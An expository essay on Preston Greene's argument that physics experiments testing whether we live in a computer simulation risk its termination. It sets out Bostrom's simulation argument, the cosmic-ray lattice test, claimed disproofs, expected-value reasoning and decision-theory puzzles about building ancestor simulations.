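# Preston Greene on the risk of testing whether we live in a simulation

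## Before Greene: the simulation argument, the fear of termination and the first proposed tests (2001 to 2017)

The philosopher Preston Greene argues that experiments to find out whether our world is a computer simulation could lead to its destruction, because whoever runs the simulation might end it once the inhabitants discover what they are. Greene (2018) made this argument in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, and added that building detailed simulations of our own ancestors carries a similar danger. The claim drew attention because physicists' proposals for such experiments had already received worldwide press coverage, and because Greene (2019) repeated the warning in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* in the *New York Times*.

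Greene's warning matters little to anyone who thinks the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a computer simulation, has no chance of being true. Greene bases its probability on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated in draft in 2001 and published in 2003.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom imagines a civilisation far ahead of ours in technology, which he calls "posthuman". Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations: detailed simulations of its own history, or of variations on it, with conscious inhabitants. It could also run a great many of them. Greene repeats a conservative estimate that one computer, using only mechanisms we already understand, could simulate the whole history of humankind a million times every second. Simulated people would then vastly outnumber people at the basement level, the level of reality that is not itself simulated.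 Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no civilisation that could run many of them chooses to.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The arithmetic is short. Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the share of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *f*<sub>I</sub> the share of those with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If every history, simulated or not, contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is

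*f*<sub>sim</sub> = (*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N*) / (*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N* + 1).

If there are 999 simulated histories and one unsimulated one, the product is 999, and 99.9% of people are in simulations. If only one civilisation in a hundred survives, only one survivor in a hundred wants to simulate its past, and each of these runs a million simulations, the product is 100, and the simulated share is still about 99%. With *N* at a million, the share falls to a half only when *f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> falls to one in a million. This is why the first two options have to be worded as strongly as "almost all" and "almost no".

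The argument needs two assumptions to get from these counts to a conclusion about us. The first is that minds can run on computers, because what makes a state conscious is the structure of the computation and not the material that performs it. Greene reports that most people working in the philosophy of mind accept this. In Inside Science's *What if Reality Was Really Just Sim Universe?* (2012), the physicist Jim Kakalios objected that we do not understand consciousness and that talk of simulated universes glosses over the problem. If he is right to worry, a perfect simulation of human history might contain no conscious beings.

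The other assumption is what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If you cannot tell which member of a group of observers you are, your confidence that you belong to some part of the group should equal that part's share of the whole. In the example with 999 simulated histories, you should be 99.9% confident that you are in one of them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) defends the principle by arguing that if everyone guessed that they live in an early generation, before any simulations exist, almost everyone would be wrong. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has disputed Bostrom's use of indifference, and Bostrom replied in 2005.

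None of this establishes the third option. The Harvard physicist Lisa Randall, in a debate reported in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, put the chance that we are in a simulation at "effectively zero", partly because she could not see why a higher species would want to simulate us. Her view is the second option or close to it, which is consistent with the argument. Bostrom remarks that people often find one of the three options obvious but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them, if not all, are overconfident. He himself gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability". Greene takes him to recommend splitting our confidence evenly among the three options, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three.

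One in three is a strange probability for what sounds like a sceptical fantasy. Philosophers have long discussed the possibility that a demon deceives us about everything, or that we are brains in vats, but a sceptic who brings up the demon gives no reason to believe in it and argues only that we cannot rule it out. Bostrom grants that the world is much as we take it to be, then uses what we know about computing to raise the probability that we live in a simulation. Greene adds, following the philosopher David Chalmers, that living in a simulation would leave most everyday beliefs intact. People who learned that they were in one would still have hands, and would only have discovered something surprising about what hands are made of.

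The argument relies on evidence about computers, which a simulated person might not be able to trust. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third option is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computing is as good as it looks and the argument works. At least one of the three options is true in either case.

The difference from scepticism matters to Greene's project because a danger might be a reason to cancel an experiment if it depends on a hypothesis with a probability of one in three, but not if it depends on a mere possibility.

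### Termination before Greene

If we live in a simulation, its simulators can presumably switch it off. In March 2001, contributors to a mailing list that was discussing Bostrom's argument were already debating when and why simulators might do this. In a post titled *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Bostrom (2001) thought it likely that simulators would often terminate simulations that came to need a lot of resources. He concluded that the best we could hope for was his second option, a future in which hardly anyone runs simulations. In the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) replied to Mark Walker, who had pointed out that everything depends on what the experimenters want. If they want to study worlds whose inhabitants are unaware of the simulation, and they end the ones whose inhabitants catch on, then we ought to behave as though we are not in one. Greene's argument against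 testing develops the same idea, whether or not he knew of this remark.

In the essay *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) starts from the rule that people making decisions should weigh each world they might inhabit by its probability, so even a modest chance of living in a simulation should have some influence on what they do. He then imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one guest from the future can attend. If the guest wanders into the city, the simulators may erase the partygoers to make room for people in the street. If the guest gets bored, the simulation may end early. A partygoer who knew this would try to keep everyone amused and would not save for retirement.

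We do not know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the same behavior makes sense, on average, across the simulations we might be in. He advises readers to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep famous people interested, since a famous person may be a simulator in disguise. The cosmologist Max Tegmark gave similar advice more briefly at the debate that Scientific American covered, telling people to do interesting things "so the simulators don't shut you down".

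One passage in Hanson's essay comes much closer to Greene's argument. Hanson writes that if simulations tend to end when enough of their inhabitants become confident that they live in one, anyone who wants to live long might want to prevent that confidence from spreading. He sees no harm in ordinary speculation, because the simulators' real ancestors presumably speculated too, and a simulated world in which too few people did so might seem suspicious.

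Hanson guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people have for making simulations today, and he admits that future motives will differ in ways we cannot foresee. His guesses therefore give little support to any particular piece of advice. Bostrom later judged that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak and partly offset by others.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) lists termination among the existential risks, which he defines as those whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He calls relatively sudden disasters that end in extinction "bangs" and ranks them roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear holocaust second, and "We're living in a simulation and it gets shut down" third, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence, engineered pathogens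 and asteroids (tenth).

Greene cites this ranking as making termination the third most probable cause of human extinction. Bostrom is a little more tentative, offering the order as a basis for discussion and giving no figure for termination. He also says little about causes, except that our own actions or something outside our control might prompt the simulators to end the simulation.

Bostrom gave a more specific reason to expect termination in his 2003 paper. All computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on hardware at the basement level, the reality that is not itself simulated. If a simulated civilisation becomes posthuman and starts running its own simulations, that hardware must run those too, and Bostrom thought that even one such civilisation might require too much computing power. If so, we should expect our simulation to be terminated at about the time we become posthuman.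 The journalist John Tierney, writing in the *New York Times* in 2007, pictured the end as a message on the designer's screen reading "Game Over". Greene later used the computing power required by these nested simulations as an argument against building them.

By the time Greene wrote, several authors had named termination as a risk and suggested boredom, expense and discovery as possible triggers. Discovery had received the least attention. It also seemed the least pressing, because until 2012 nobody had described a practical way for physicists to discover that we live in a simulation.

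### The cosmic-ray test

The proposal that prompted Greene's paper came out of ordinary nuclear physics. To calculate how the strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, physicists simulate a tiny world in which a lattice replaces continuous space and time. The lattice is a grid of points with three dimensions for space and one for time, and the simulated world contains nothing between the points except the links that join them. In 2012 these worlds were a few femtometres across. A femtometre is 10<sup>-15</sup> m, roughly the size of a proton.

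Lattice simulations cover only small regions because the computation they require grows roughly as *L*<sup>5</sup>/*b*<sup>6</sup>, where *L* is the width of the simulated region and *b* is the spacing between grid points. Halving the spacing multiplies the computation by 64. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, supposed that our simulators use the same technique on a cosmic scale and looked for traces that the grid would leave.

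The main trace is a loss of rotational symmetry. In continuous space, turning an experiment through any angle does not change its result. A cubic grid looks the same after a quarter turn but not after an eighth of a turn, because its points are spaced differently along the axes and the diagonals. This hardly affects slow particles, since their wavelengths span a huge number of grid points. The wavelength shrinks as momentum rises, and when it approaches the grid spacing, a particle's behavior starts to depend on its direction of travel.

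The formula for a massless particle such as a photon makes this concrete. In continuous space its energy *E* equals its momentum *k*, in units where the speed of light and Planck's reduced constant are both 1. On the lattice the relation is

sinh²(*bE*/2) = sin²(*bk*<sub>x</sub>/2) + sin²(*bk*<sub>y</sub>/2) + sin²(*bk*<sub>z</sub>/2).

If the particle has a momentum of 2/*b*, its energy is about 1.53/*b* when it moves along an axis of the grid and about 1.68/*b*, or 10% more, when it moves along the long diagonal of a grid cube. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference shrinks to about one part in 90,000. The search for a grid therefore requires the most energetic particles available, which are cosmic rays, because they reach energies far beyond those of any accelerator.

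Cosmic rays also have a natural energy limit, unrelated to simulations. Protons above a certain energy lose energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. Physicists call this limit the Greisen–Zatsepin–Kuzmin (GZK) cutoff. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, puts it at around 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> electronvolts. Beane and colleagues give a figure about twelve times higher, but their bound is an order-of-magnitude estimate in any case.

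Beane and colleagues derive the bound from cosmic rays. A lattice with spacing *b* caps particle energies at about 1/*b*, so a coarser grid has a lower cap. Cosmic rays have been observed up to roughly the GZK energy, so the cap cannot be lower than that. The spacing can therefore be at most about 10<sup>-12</sup> femtometres, a trillionth of the width of a proton, which means 1/*b* is at least about 10<sup>11</sup> GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). They also tried precision measurements of the muon's magnetism and of the strength of electromagnetism, but the resulting limits were hundreds to thousands of times weaker.

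The bound on the grid spacing came from existing data. The proposed test is to map where in the sky the most energetic cosmic rays come from. If the grid, rather than the microwave background, limits their energy, their distribution should show the symmetry of a cube. Martin Savage, one of the three physicists, called this "the first testable signature of such an idea" in a University of Washington press release of December 2012. The test would work only for a narrow range of spacings. If the spacing is much finer than the bound, the GZK cutoff removes the particles that could have revealed the grid, and the sky looks as it would without one.

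The test also requires the simulators to compute the universe from its basic physics, on a classical computer, using a rigid cubic grid. Beane and colleagues further assume the least computationally demanding version of the technique, without the corrections that human physicists already apply to suppress errors from the grid. They concede that only the very earliest universe simulations would be likely to lack such corrections, and that the corrections would hide most of the evidence. They still argue that discovery always remains possible in principle, because simulators with finite resources cannot shrink the grid spacing to zero.

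Kakalios told Inside Science that neither outcome would settle much. If physicists found no pattern, the simulators might have used a different grid, and any pattern they did find might just be "the way space-time is". He still thought physicists should make such measurements, for reasons unrelated to simulations.

Bostrom objects that simulators able to create conscious inhabitants would have little reason to use such a crude method, and that laying a uniform grid over the entire observable universe would be "wildly computationally profligate". He expects them to represent our surroundings roughly and add convincing detail where someone looks, faking instrument readings if necessary.

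This objection is stronger than the point about corrections because it follows from the simulation argument itself. The argument bases the hypothesis's probability on the number of simulations a civilisation could run, and a fixed amount of computing power can run far more partial simulations than complete ones. If we are in a simulation, it is probably a partial one, but the cosmic-ray test is designed to detect a complete one. Beane and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to cover every kind of simulation, only the kind whose workings physicists already understand.

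A later proposal did aim at simulations that fill in detail on demand. *On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) described variants of the double-slit experiment, which shows light behaving as a wave or as particles. These variants would check whether the outcome depends on when information becomes available to an observer and not on when a detector registers it. In August 2019 Greene wrote that nobody had yet carried out any of the proposed experiments, and that as far as he knew, none of the physicists who proposed them had considered whether they might be dangerous.

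## Greene's case against testing (2018 to 2020)

A simulation probe, meaning a physical experiment to detect whether our world is simulated, can turn out in two ways. It may find nothing unusual, which Greene calls the boring result, or it may show that we are simulated, which he calls the shocking result. He argues that the boring result is worth almost nothing and that the shocking result might end our world. He does not number his premises, but they come to this:

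1. If we live in an ancestor simulation, there is a serious chance that it is a counterfactual historical simulation, one run to learn what would have happened had the past been different.
2. If the inhabitants of such a simulation discover what they are, and the discovery changes the course of their history, the simulation stops producing reliable data.
3. Simulators might respond by terminating it.
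4. Termination would be many times worse than learning the truth would be good.
5. A boring result has negligible value.
6. A probe may therefore have negative expected value, and physicists who want to run one need to deal with the risk first.

### From discovery to termination

Greene starts from how people use simulations now. Interest seems split between research and entertainment, so he assumes that we are no more likely to be in an entertainment simulation than in a research one. Someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one simulation of it, but a researcher who wants to know what caused the war has to run a very large number, vary the starting conditions and look for trends.

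Greene could have drawn a stronger conclusion from these numbers. According to Bostrom's argument, we should reason from how many people live in each kind of world, so if research takes vastly more runs than entertainment, most simulated people live in research simulations. Greene's weaker claim is safer, though, because a popular entertainment simulation might run in millions of copies.

Suppose the simulators are studying how world wars affect the development of political systems. If people inside a run find out that they are simulated, and their politics changes as a result, the run differs from the real past in both the change the simulators introduced and the discovery. The simulators can no longer tell which of the two produced the outcome. Greene calls this kind of difficulty the relevance problem, because the run is no longer relevant to the question.

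If the simulators tried to repair the run by rewriting its physical laws or its inhabitants' psychology, they would introduce another large departure from the real past and spoil the data in the same way. Programmers today rarely make a faulty program modify itself, because they find it simpler and safer to end the program and start again. Greene makes this point about simulations that exhaust their computer's resources, but it also applies to simulations that have lost their scientific use. He admits that advanced programmers may work differently, so he concludes only that termination is a possibility worth taking seriously.

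He allows one exception. Some simulators might run a simulation specifically to study what happens when people find out that they are simulated.

Greene also has to explain why his own paper is not dangerous, since philosophical argument can also persuade people that they are simulated. He answers that philosophers at the basement level would produce the same arguments, so simulated philosophers who produce them do not make their history diverge from the real one. People at the basement level might also build a cosmic-ray detector, so building one does not cause a divergence either. But they could not get a shocking result from it, at least if such a result requires a simulation.

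Greene argues that if physicists observe an abnormality, they are either observing a reality that is not the basement level or experiencing an illusion that the program created, and that in both cases we live in a simulation. His argument leaves out a third possibility, that the basement level itself has odd physics. Kakalios raised this possibility about the cosmic-ray test when he said that a grid pattern might just be how space-time is. *The Search for Technosignatures* lists, among the possible signs of a simulation, resource-saving shortcuts that appear to us as quantum phenomena, but physicists have known about quantum phenomena for a century and mostly take them to be how nature works.

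Physicists would therefore probably dispute a real shocking result, at least at first, and their argument might not change history enough to spoil anyone's data. The dangerous outcome is still possible, but less likely than Greene's presentation suggests.

### Russian roulette

Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette. If the gun fires, it proves that it was loaded but kills the player, and if it doesn't, the player has only weak evidence that it is empty. The test is worth taking only for someone who places an enormous value on that weak evidence.

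How weak is the evidence? Take a six-chamber revolver that you think is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet. After one click, the chance that it is loaded falls from 50% to about 45%. A simulation probe would usually tell us much less. Suppose we give the simulation hypothesis one chance in three, and suppose that a probe would detect only one simulation in a thousand, because most simulators do not use the crude technique it looks for. A boring result then lowers the probability from 33.33% to 33.31%. (Both calculations are illustrations and not Greene's.)

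Greene goes further and says that no experiment could show that we are not simulated, because the observations might all be part of the program. Chalmers made the same point at the debate that Scientific American covered. To prove that we are not simulated, an experimenter would have to show that nobody could program a simulation to contain those observations.

### Claimed proofs that we are not simulated

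Several physicists' results have been presented to the public as that kind of proof. In *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) studied the limits of quantum Monte Carlo, a standard method for calculating the behavior of many quantum particles on an ordinary computer. The method replaces the quantum system with a collection of configurations, gives each a weight, and samples them as though the weights were probabilities. It breaks down when some weights are negative or complex, which physicists call the sign problem.

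Redescribing the system sometimes makes all the weights positive again. Ringel and Kovrizhin proved that no local redescription can do this for a class of systems whose edges carry excitations in one direction only. Positive weights would require every excitation to have a partner travelling the other way along the same edge.

A PBS headline that Greene quotes turned this into "Physicists Confirm That We're Not Living In a Computer Simulation". Greene answers that the result concerns how hard it is to compute certain quantum systems, while simulators would only have to compute what we observe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Because you asked* (2017), pointed out that Ringel and Kovrizhin never made the claim in the headline, and gave four reasons why it does not follow:

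- The proof covers one family of algorithms.
- Nobody had proved that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate quantum ones.
- The simulators might have a quantum computer.
- A slow classical computer could spend a trillion years on each second of our experience, and we would not notice.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) set out to refute the hypothesis in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He starts from two physical limits: the information a region can hold grows with its surface area, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He then estimates the information and energy that three simulations would require.

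Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to fail, would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the Earth in the same detail would take about as much energy as a globular cluster of stars would release if all its mass were converted to energy, and each time step would take roughly as much again.

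The least demanding version simulates the Earth only as finely as needed to match existing observations. Vazza sets its resolution by the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the whole planet before a detector at the South Pole registers them. Setting up this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to compute one second of simulated time. Aaronson's point about slow computers does little to support Greene's worry here, because even if the inhabitants might not notice the delay, researchers who need a vast number of runs certainly would.

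Bostrom replies that Vazza "misses the point", because simulators who fill in details only when somebody looks do not need a comprehensive simulation. This objection applies even to the least demanding version, which still computes the planet's whole interior whether or not anyone is examining it. Vazza concedes in a footnote that simulators could feed astronomers fake data with modest extra resources. If they can fake what a telescope records, it is hard to see why they could not also fake what a neutrino detector records.

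Vazza answers that many people sharing one consistent world, and doing experiments in it, would quickly force the simulation back to the detailed model of the Earth. Edge and Brown (2026) challenged the paper in a commentary in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. In their account of it on Simulism, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they complain that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it. They are right that the dispute depends on this step.

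Their other complaint, that Vazza assumes the simulators share our physics, matters less here because simulators recreating their own past would have physics like ours. Vazza grants that universes with very different physical constants could simulate ours. He stood by his view on social media (Vazza 2026), and joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever. A preprint that adds "from a Biological Point of View" to Vazza's title proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers require them, which would greatly reduce the computation needed.

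In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It shows that any consistent system with a finite list of axioms and enough resources to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can derive. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe cannot be one. UBC Okanagan called this a mathematical proof in its press release, *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025).

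Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can easily compute the next step. Limits on what we can prove about a process therefore don't prevent a computer from running it. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to find a physical process that must solve an uncomputable problem to reach its next state, and nobody has found one.

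Greene's distinction between simulating a world and simulating observations of it would apply even then. Humans have made only finitely many measurements, and a computer can store and display any finite list. So none of these results overturns his claim that experiments cannot prove we are unsimulated. Vazza's result comes closest to counting as evidence, because it rules out the ways of simulating us that need the most resources, but Bostrom never thought those likely.

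### Weighing the outcomes

If a boring result is worth almost nothing, a probe's value depends on the shocking result. Greene compares the decision with the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Before it opened, some members of the public feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes, but a 2003 study concluded that the collisions posed no threat. Greene writes that if the physicists had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, the expected rewards would have had to be extreme, and someone would have had to show that safer research could not deliver them.

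He turns this into a general rule, the scientific-conduct premise: it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it destroys us is exceedingly small. He imagines a proposal for a collider experiment that will probably find nothing interesting, but might reveal a shocking truth and annihilate the universe in the process. He suspects that people tolerate simulation tests only because the danger sounds like science fiction. The physicists who want to run these tests cannot dismiss the danger that way, since they take the hypothesis seriously enough to test it.

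Greene gives no numbers for the probes themselves, so the following sum is an illustration and not his own. Let *p* be the chance of a shocking result, *t* the chance of termination if one occurs, *K* the value of knowing that we are simulated, and *L* the loss if our world ends. If a boring result is worth nothing, the expected value of the probe is

*p* × [(1 − *t*) × *K* − *t* × *L*].

This is positive only if *t* is less than *K*/(*K* + *L*). The chance of a shocking result scales the gain and the loss equally, so it drops out of the condition, and a low chance does not justify the test in this version of the calculation. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, *t* must be below about one in a million. Someone would need to be very confident about the simulators to set *t* that low.

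It becomes a defence once a boring result has some value *b*, for example because the measurement is useful as ordinary physics. The expected value is then

(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × [(1 − *t*) × *K* − *t* × *L*].

With *p* at one in a million, *t* at 1%, *K* at 1 and *L* at a million, the second part comes to a loss of about 0.01. The probe is worth running if the ordinary physics is worth more than about a hundredth of what it would be worth to learn that we are simulated. Other assumptions give very different answers:

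| Chance of a shocking result (*p*) | Chance of termination after one (*t*) | Loss (*L*), with *K* = 1 | Value *b* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1% | 1 million | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 billion | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 0.000009 |

The 1-in-3,000 row is based on the earlier example, in which we give the hypothesis a one-in-three chance of being true and the probe would detect one simulation in a thousand.

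Greene treats the benefit of the boring result as negligible because it would be such weak evidence about whether we are simulated. But a map of where the most energetic cosmic rays come from would interest physicists even apart from the simulation question. Greene could answer that they should get that benefit more safely, perhaps by drawing the map without checking it for the symmetry of a cube. This would work only if nobody else checked the map either.

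The scientific-conduct premise is a less clear guide than the calculation. With the numbers in the table's top row, the total chance that the probe destroys us is one in a hundred million, a thousand times smaller than the collider risk that Greene says only extreme rewards could justify. He does not say how small a chance must be to count as "exceedingly improbable", so a physicist could accept his rule and still run the probe.

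The size of *L* is also open to dispute. A referee suggested to Greene that termination might be much less bad than the destruction of a basement-level civilisation, because conscious life would continue elsewhere, perhaps including people very like us in parallel simulations. Greene replies that many cosmologists think the same is true if we are at the basement level, because the universe is probably infinite and contains other beings just like us. Few people would see that as a reason to worry less about the end of the world.

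Testing could also benefit us, since simulators might reward us for working out that we are simulated. Greene accepted that a large enough reward could in principle justify a test, but he knew of nobody who had seriously defended testing on this ground.

### Pascal's Wager

The most common reply to Greene was that he had reinvented Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that we should bet on God because doing so has infinite expected value, while not doing so has only finite expected value. Greene also argues that we should change our behavior because of what a creator might do.

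Following a survey by the philosopher Alan Hájek, Greene sorts the main objections to Pascal's wager into three groups and argues that his case escapes them all. Some critics give God's existence a probability of zero. Anyone who does the same for the simulation hypothesis already knows how a probe will turn out and has no reason to run it. Others object that infinite value makes no sense or breaks the argument, but Greene needs only a large finite loss. The rest argue that there might be a different god, or one who dislikes people who believe for gain. Greene thinks the infinities make this objection strong, because any rival god with a probability above zero would also offer an infinite expected reward.

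This answers the charge as stated. With finite values, rival possibilities do not automatically undermine the calculation, but we still have to weigh them in the ordinary way. The simulators in Greene's exception, who want to see how people react to the discovery, might end a run in which nobody discovers anything. If *r* is the chance that a shocking result saves us from termination, the loss depends on *t* − *r*, not on *t* alone. When *L* is a million times *K*, a difference of a few parts in a million can change the conclusion.

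The relevance problem gives Greene a reason to think *t* is larger than *r*. It draws on research methods that people already use, whereas Pascal's opponents could invent gods at will. Greene remarks that Hanson's advice on how to please the simulators resembles the Wager more than his own argument does. But he gives no estimate of *t*, and without one his argument supports caution more than a ban on tests.

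### The *New York Times* essay

On 10 August 2019, Greene made the case to a general audience in the *New York Times*, using a new comparison with drug trials. Patients in a trial must not know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. If they find out, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. Greene wrote that a civilisation that created our universe for research would likewise need us not to find out that we live in a simulation.

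The comparison explains the relevance problem, since in both cases the subjects' knowledge contaminates the data. It is less useful for predicting what the simulators would do next. Researchers who cancel a trial send the patients home, and Greene gives no separate reason in the essay to expect that simulators would do anything worse than stop collecting data. To argue that they would end the simulation, he needs the paper's point that programmers find it easier to end a faulty program than to repair it.

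Greene also makes stronger claims in his newspaper essay than in the paper. In the paper, he calls his conclusions provisional and says that probes "may have negative expected value". In the essay, he says the results of a probe will be "either extremely uninteresting or spectacularly dangerous", and he leaves out the possibility, raised in the paper, of simulations designed to study such a discovery. He quotes the physicist George Smoot, who estimated that there might be as many as 10<sup>12</sup> simulated people for every real one and said, "You are a simulation and physics can prove it." By Greene's reasoning, a person who accepts those odds has more reason than almost anyone to fear such a proof.

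## Greene's companion argument: the risk of building ancestor simulations

Greene discusses the danger of building ancestor simulations before he turns to probes, although nobody can build one yet. His reasoning leads him to advise against building such simulations and to conclude that we are probably not simulated. That conclusion fits awkwardly with his warning about probes.

### The hanging problem

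If you used your computer to simulate yourself working at it, the simulated computer would have to run the same simulation, which would contain another computer running it, so the program would never finish. Greene calls this the hanging problem. Ancestor simulations would face it as soon as their inhabitants could run ancestor simulations of their own.

Suppose every civilisation with the technology runs a million histories, and all of those histories reach the same stage. The second level then contains 10<sup>12</sup> histories and the third 10<sup>18</sup>, and the computer at the basement level has to run them all. Greene points out that even one simulation containing a computer like the simulators' own would take up so much capacity that the simulators could not run many at once.

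This problem arises in simulations that save computation by computing only what the inhabitants notice. The inhabitants would notice if their computers gave wrong answers, so the simulation has to do those computers' calculations. A simulation that tracks every particle avoids the problem because it does the same work whether the particles form a rock or a computer. But if we are simulated, we are probably in the kind that saves computation.

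The usual way to stop an endless loop is to end the program. Rewriting the simulated world so that nobody in it builds computers capable of running such simulations would spoil a research simulation. The obvious rule is therefore to end each simulation before its inhabitants start one of their own.

If a civilisation that adopts this rule is itself simulated, its simulators probably faced the same problem and may well have adopted the same rule. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) write in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that someone who sets up such a rule has "given herself the death penalty", because she is most likely inside a simulation that already has it.

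The timing makes this worse, because a civilisation about to switch on its own ancestor simulations has neither died out early nor chosen not to run them. Bostrom wrote in *New Scientist* in 2006 that reaching this point would be "very strong evidence against the first two propositions", leaving only the third. So the builders should conclude that they are already simulated and are about to start a nested simulation.

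### Margaret's program

Greene uses a simplified case to study the decision. Margaret is a computer scientist writing a program that will simulate her own past life millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each run takes a few seconds, but from the inside it is indistinguishable from the basement level. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program. If she refrains, she lives out a natural lifespan.

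Margaret has now finished the program. She badly wants to see the results, but if she is one of the simulated Margarets, running it will kill her. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

| | Margaret is at the basement level | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

Before Margaret finished the program, she could hope that the basement-level Margaret would fail to complete it, in which case there would be no simulated Margarets. She can no longer hope for this, because either she is the basement-level Margaret and has just completed the program, or she is simulated, which is possible only if the basement-level Margaret completed it. The only remaining question is whether the basement-level Margaret uses the program. Margaret's best evidence about this is her own choice, since both have the same reasons.

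The right choice depends on how she should treat that evidence. Under evidential decision theory, she should judge each act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that she performs it. If running the program makes it 90% likely that she is simulated, its value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Refraining has a value of 0, so she should refrain.

Under causal decision theory, she should judge each act only by what it would cause. Running the program cannot turn a basement-level person into a simulated one, so she should use her present confidence, *q*, that running it would end her. The value of running the program is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, which is positive if *q* is below one half.

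But *q* depends on what Margaret expects to do. As she becomes more confident that she will run the program, she should become more confident that she is simulated, so *q* rises and running it looks like a mistake. If she leans towards refraining, *q* falls and running it looks safe again.

Greene calls this instability "heretofore unnoticed", but a forum post from before 2015 came close to it. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a user called pallas imagined a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If you press "sim", the computer creates a thousand copies of you who face what looks like the same choice. The original gets 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", while each copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim".

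Pressing "sim" is better whether you are the original or a copy, so causal decision theory always recommends it. Yet if everyone presses it, you are almost certainly a copy and can expect only about 0.2, whereas "not sim" guarantees 0.9. One commenter suggested that the puzzle would be more interesting if the copies did better by pressing "not sim", because the best choice would then depend on whether you think you are the original or a copy. Margaret's case has this structure.

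### What causal decision theory recommends

The philosopher Andy Egan used a similar case against causal decision theory in 2007. In his case, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like that unless you are one yourself, and you are confident you are not. But you also believe that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thought that under causal decision theory you should press it, and that this is plainly wrong.

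Some causal decision theorists deny that their theory gives this advice. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person keeps adjusting how likely she is to take each option until neither looks better. On this view, decision theory evaluates how confident she should be about what she will do, and does not tell her which act to choose. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least".

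In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calculates how inclined you should be to press the button. If killing the psychopaths is worth 10 and dying along with them is worth −90, you should end up 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. Arif Ahmed objects that people who are exactly indifferent between two acts have no reason to be fairly confident that they will do one of them. Schwarz answers that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and then be confident of eating from it. Bales (2020) defends causal decision theory differently, arguing that Egan's objection depends on what we count as an option.

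Greene takes Arntzenius and the decision theorist James M. Joyce to imply that Margaret has no stable answer, so causal decision theory recommends neither running the program nor refraining. He replies with another of Ahmed's examples, based on the story of a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. In Ahmed's version, the man can let an unpredictable device choose for him, and half the people who do so survive. According to Greene, the view that Arntzenius and Joyce defend implies that the man should not use the device. Greene thinks a theory with this result should not override the strong intuition that Margaret ought not to run her program.

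Greene's conclusion may hold even if he loses this dispute. He deliberately chose values in the table that make seeing the results as good as death is bad, to show that the model works even on terms that favour running the program. If death is instead a thousand times as bad as seeing the results is good, the causal value of running the program becomes (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below about one in a thousand.

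This also changes where Margaret's deliberation settles. Suppose again that running the program would make her 90% confident that she is simulated, and that refraining would make her certain that she is not. With the original values, she settles at about a 56% chance of running it, but with the larger loss this falls to about 1 in 900. (These figures are illustrations and not Greene's.) So with realistic stakes, all the theories leave her almost certain not to run the program.

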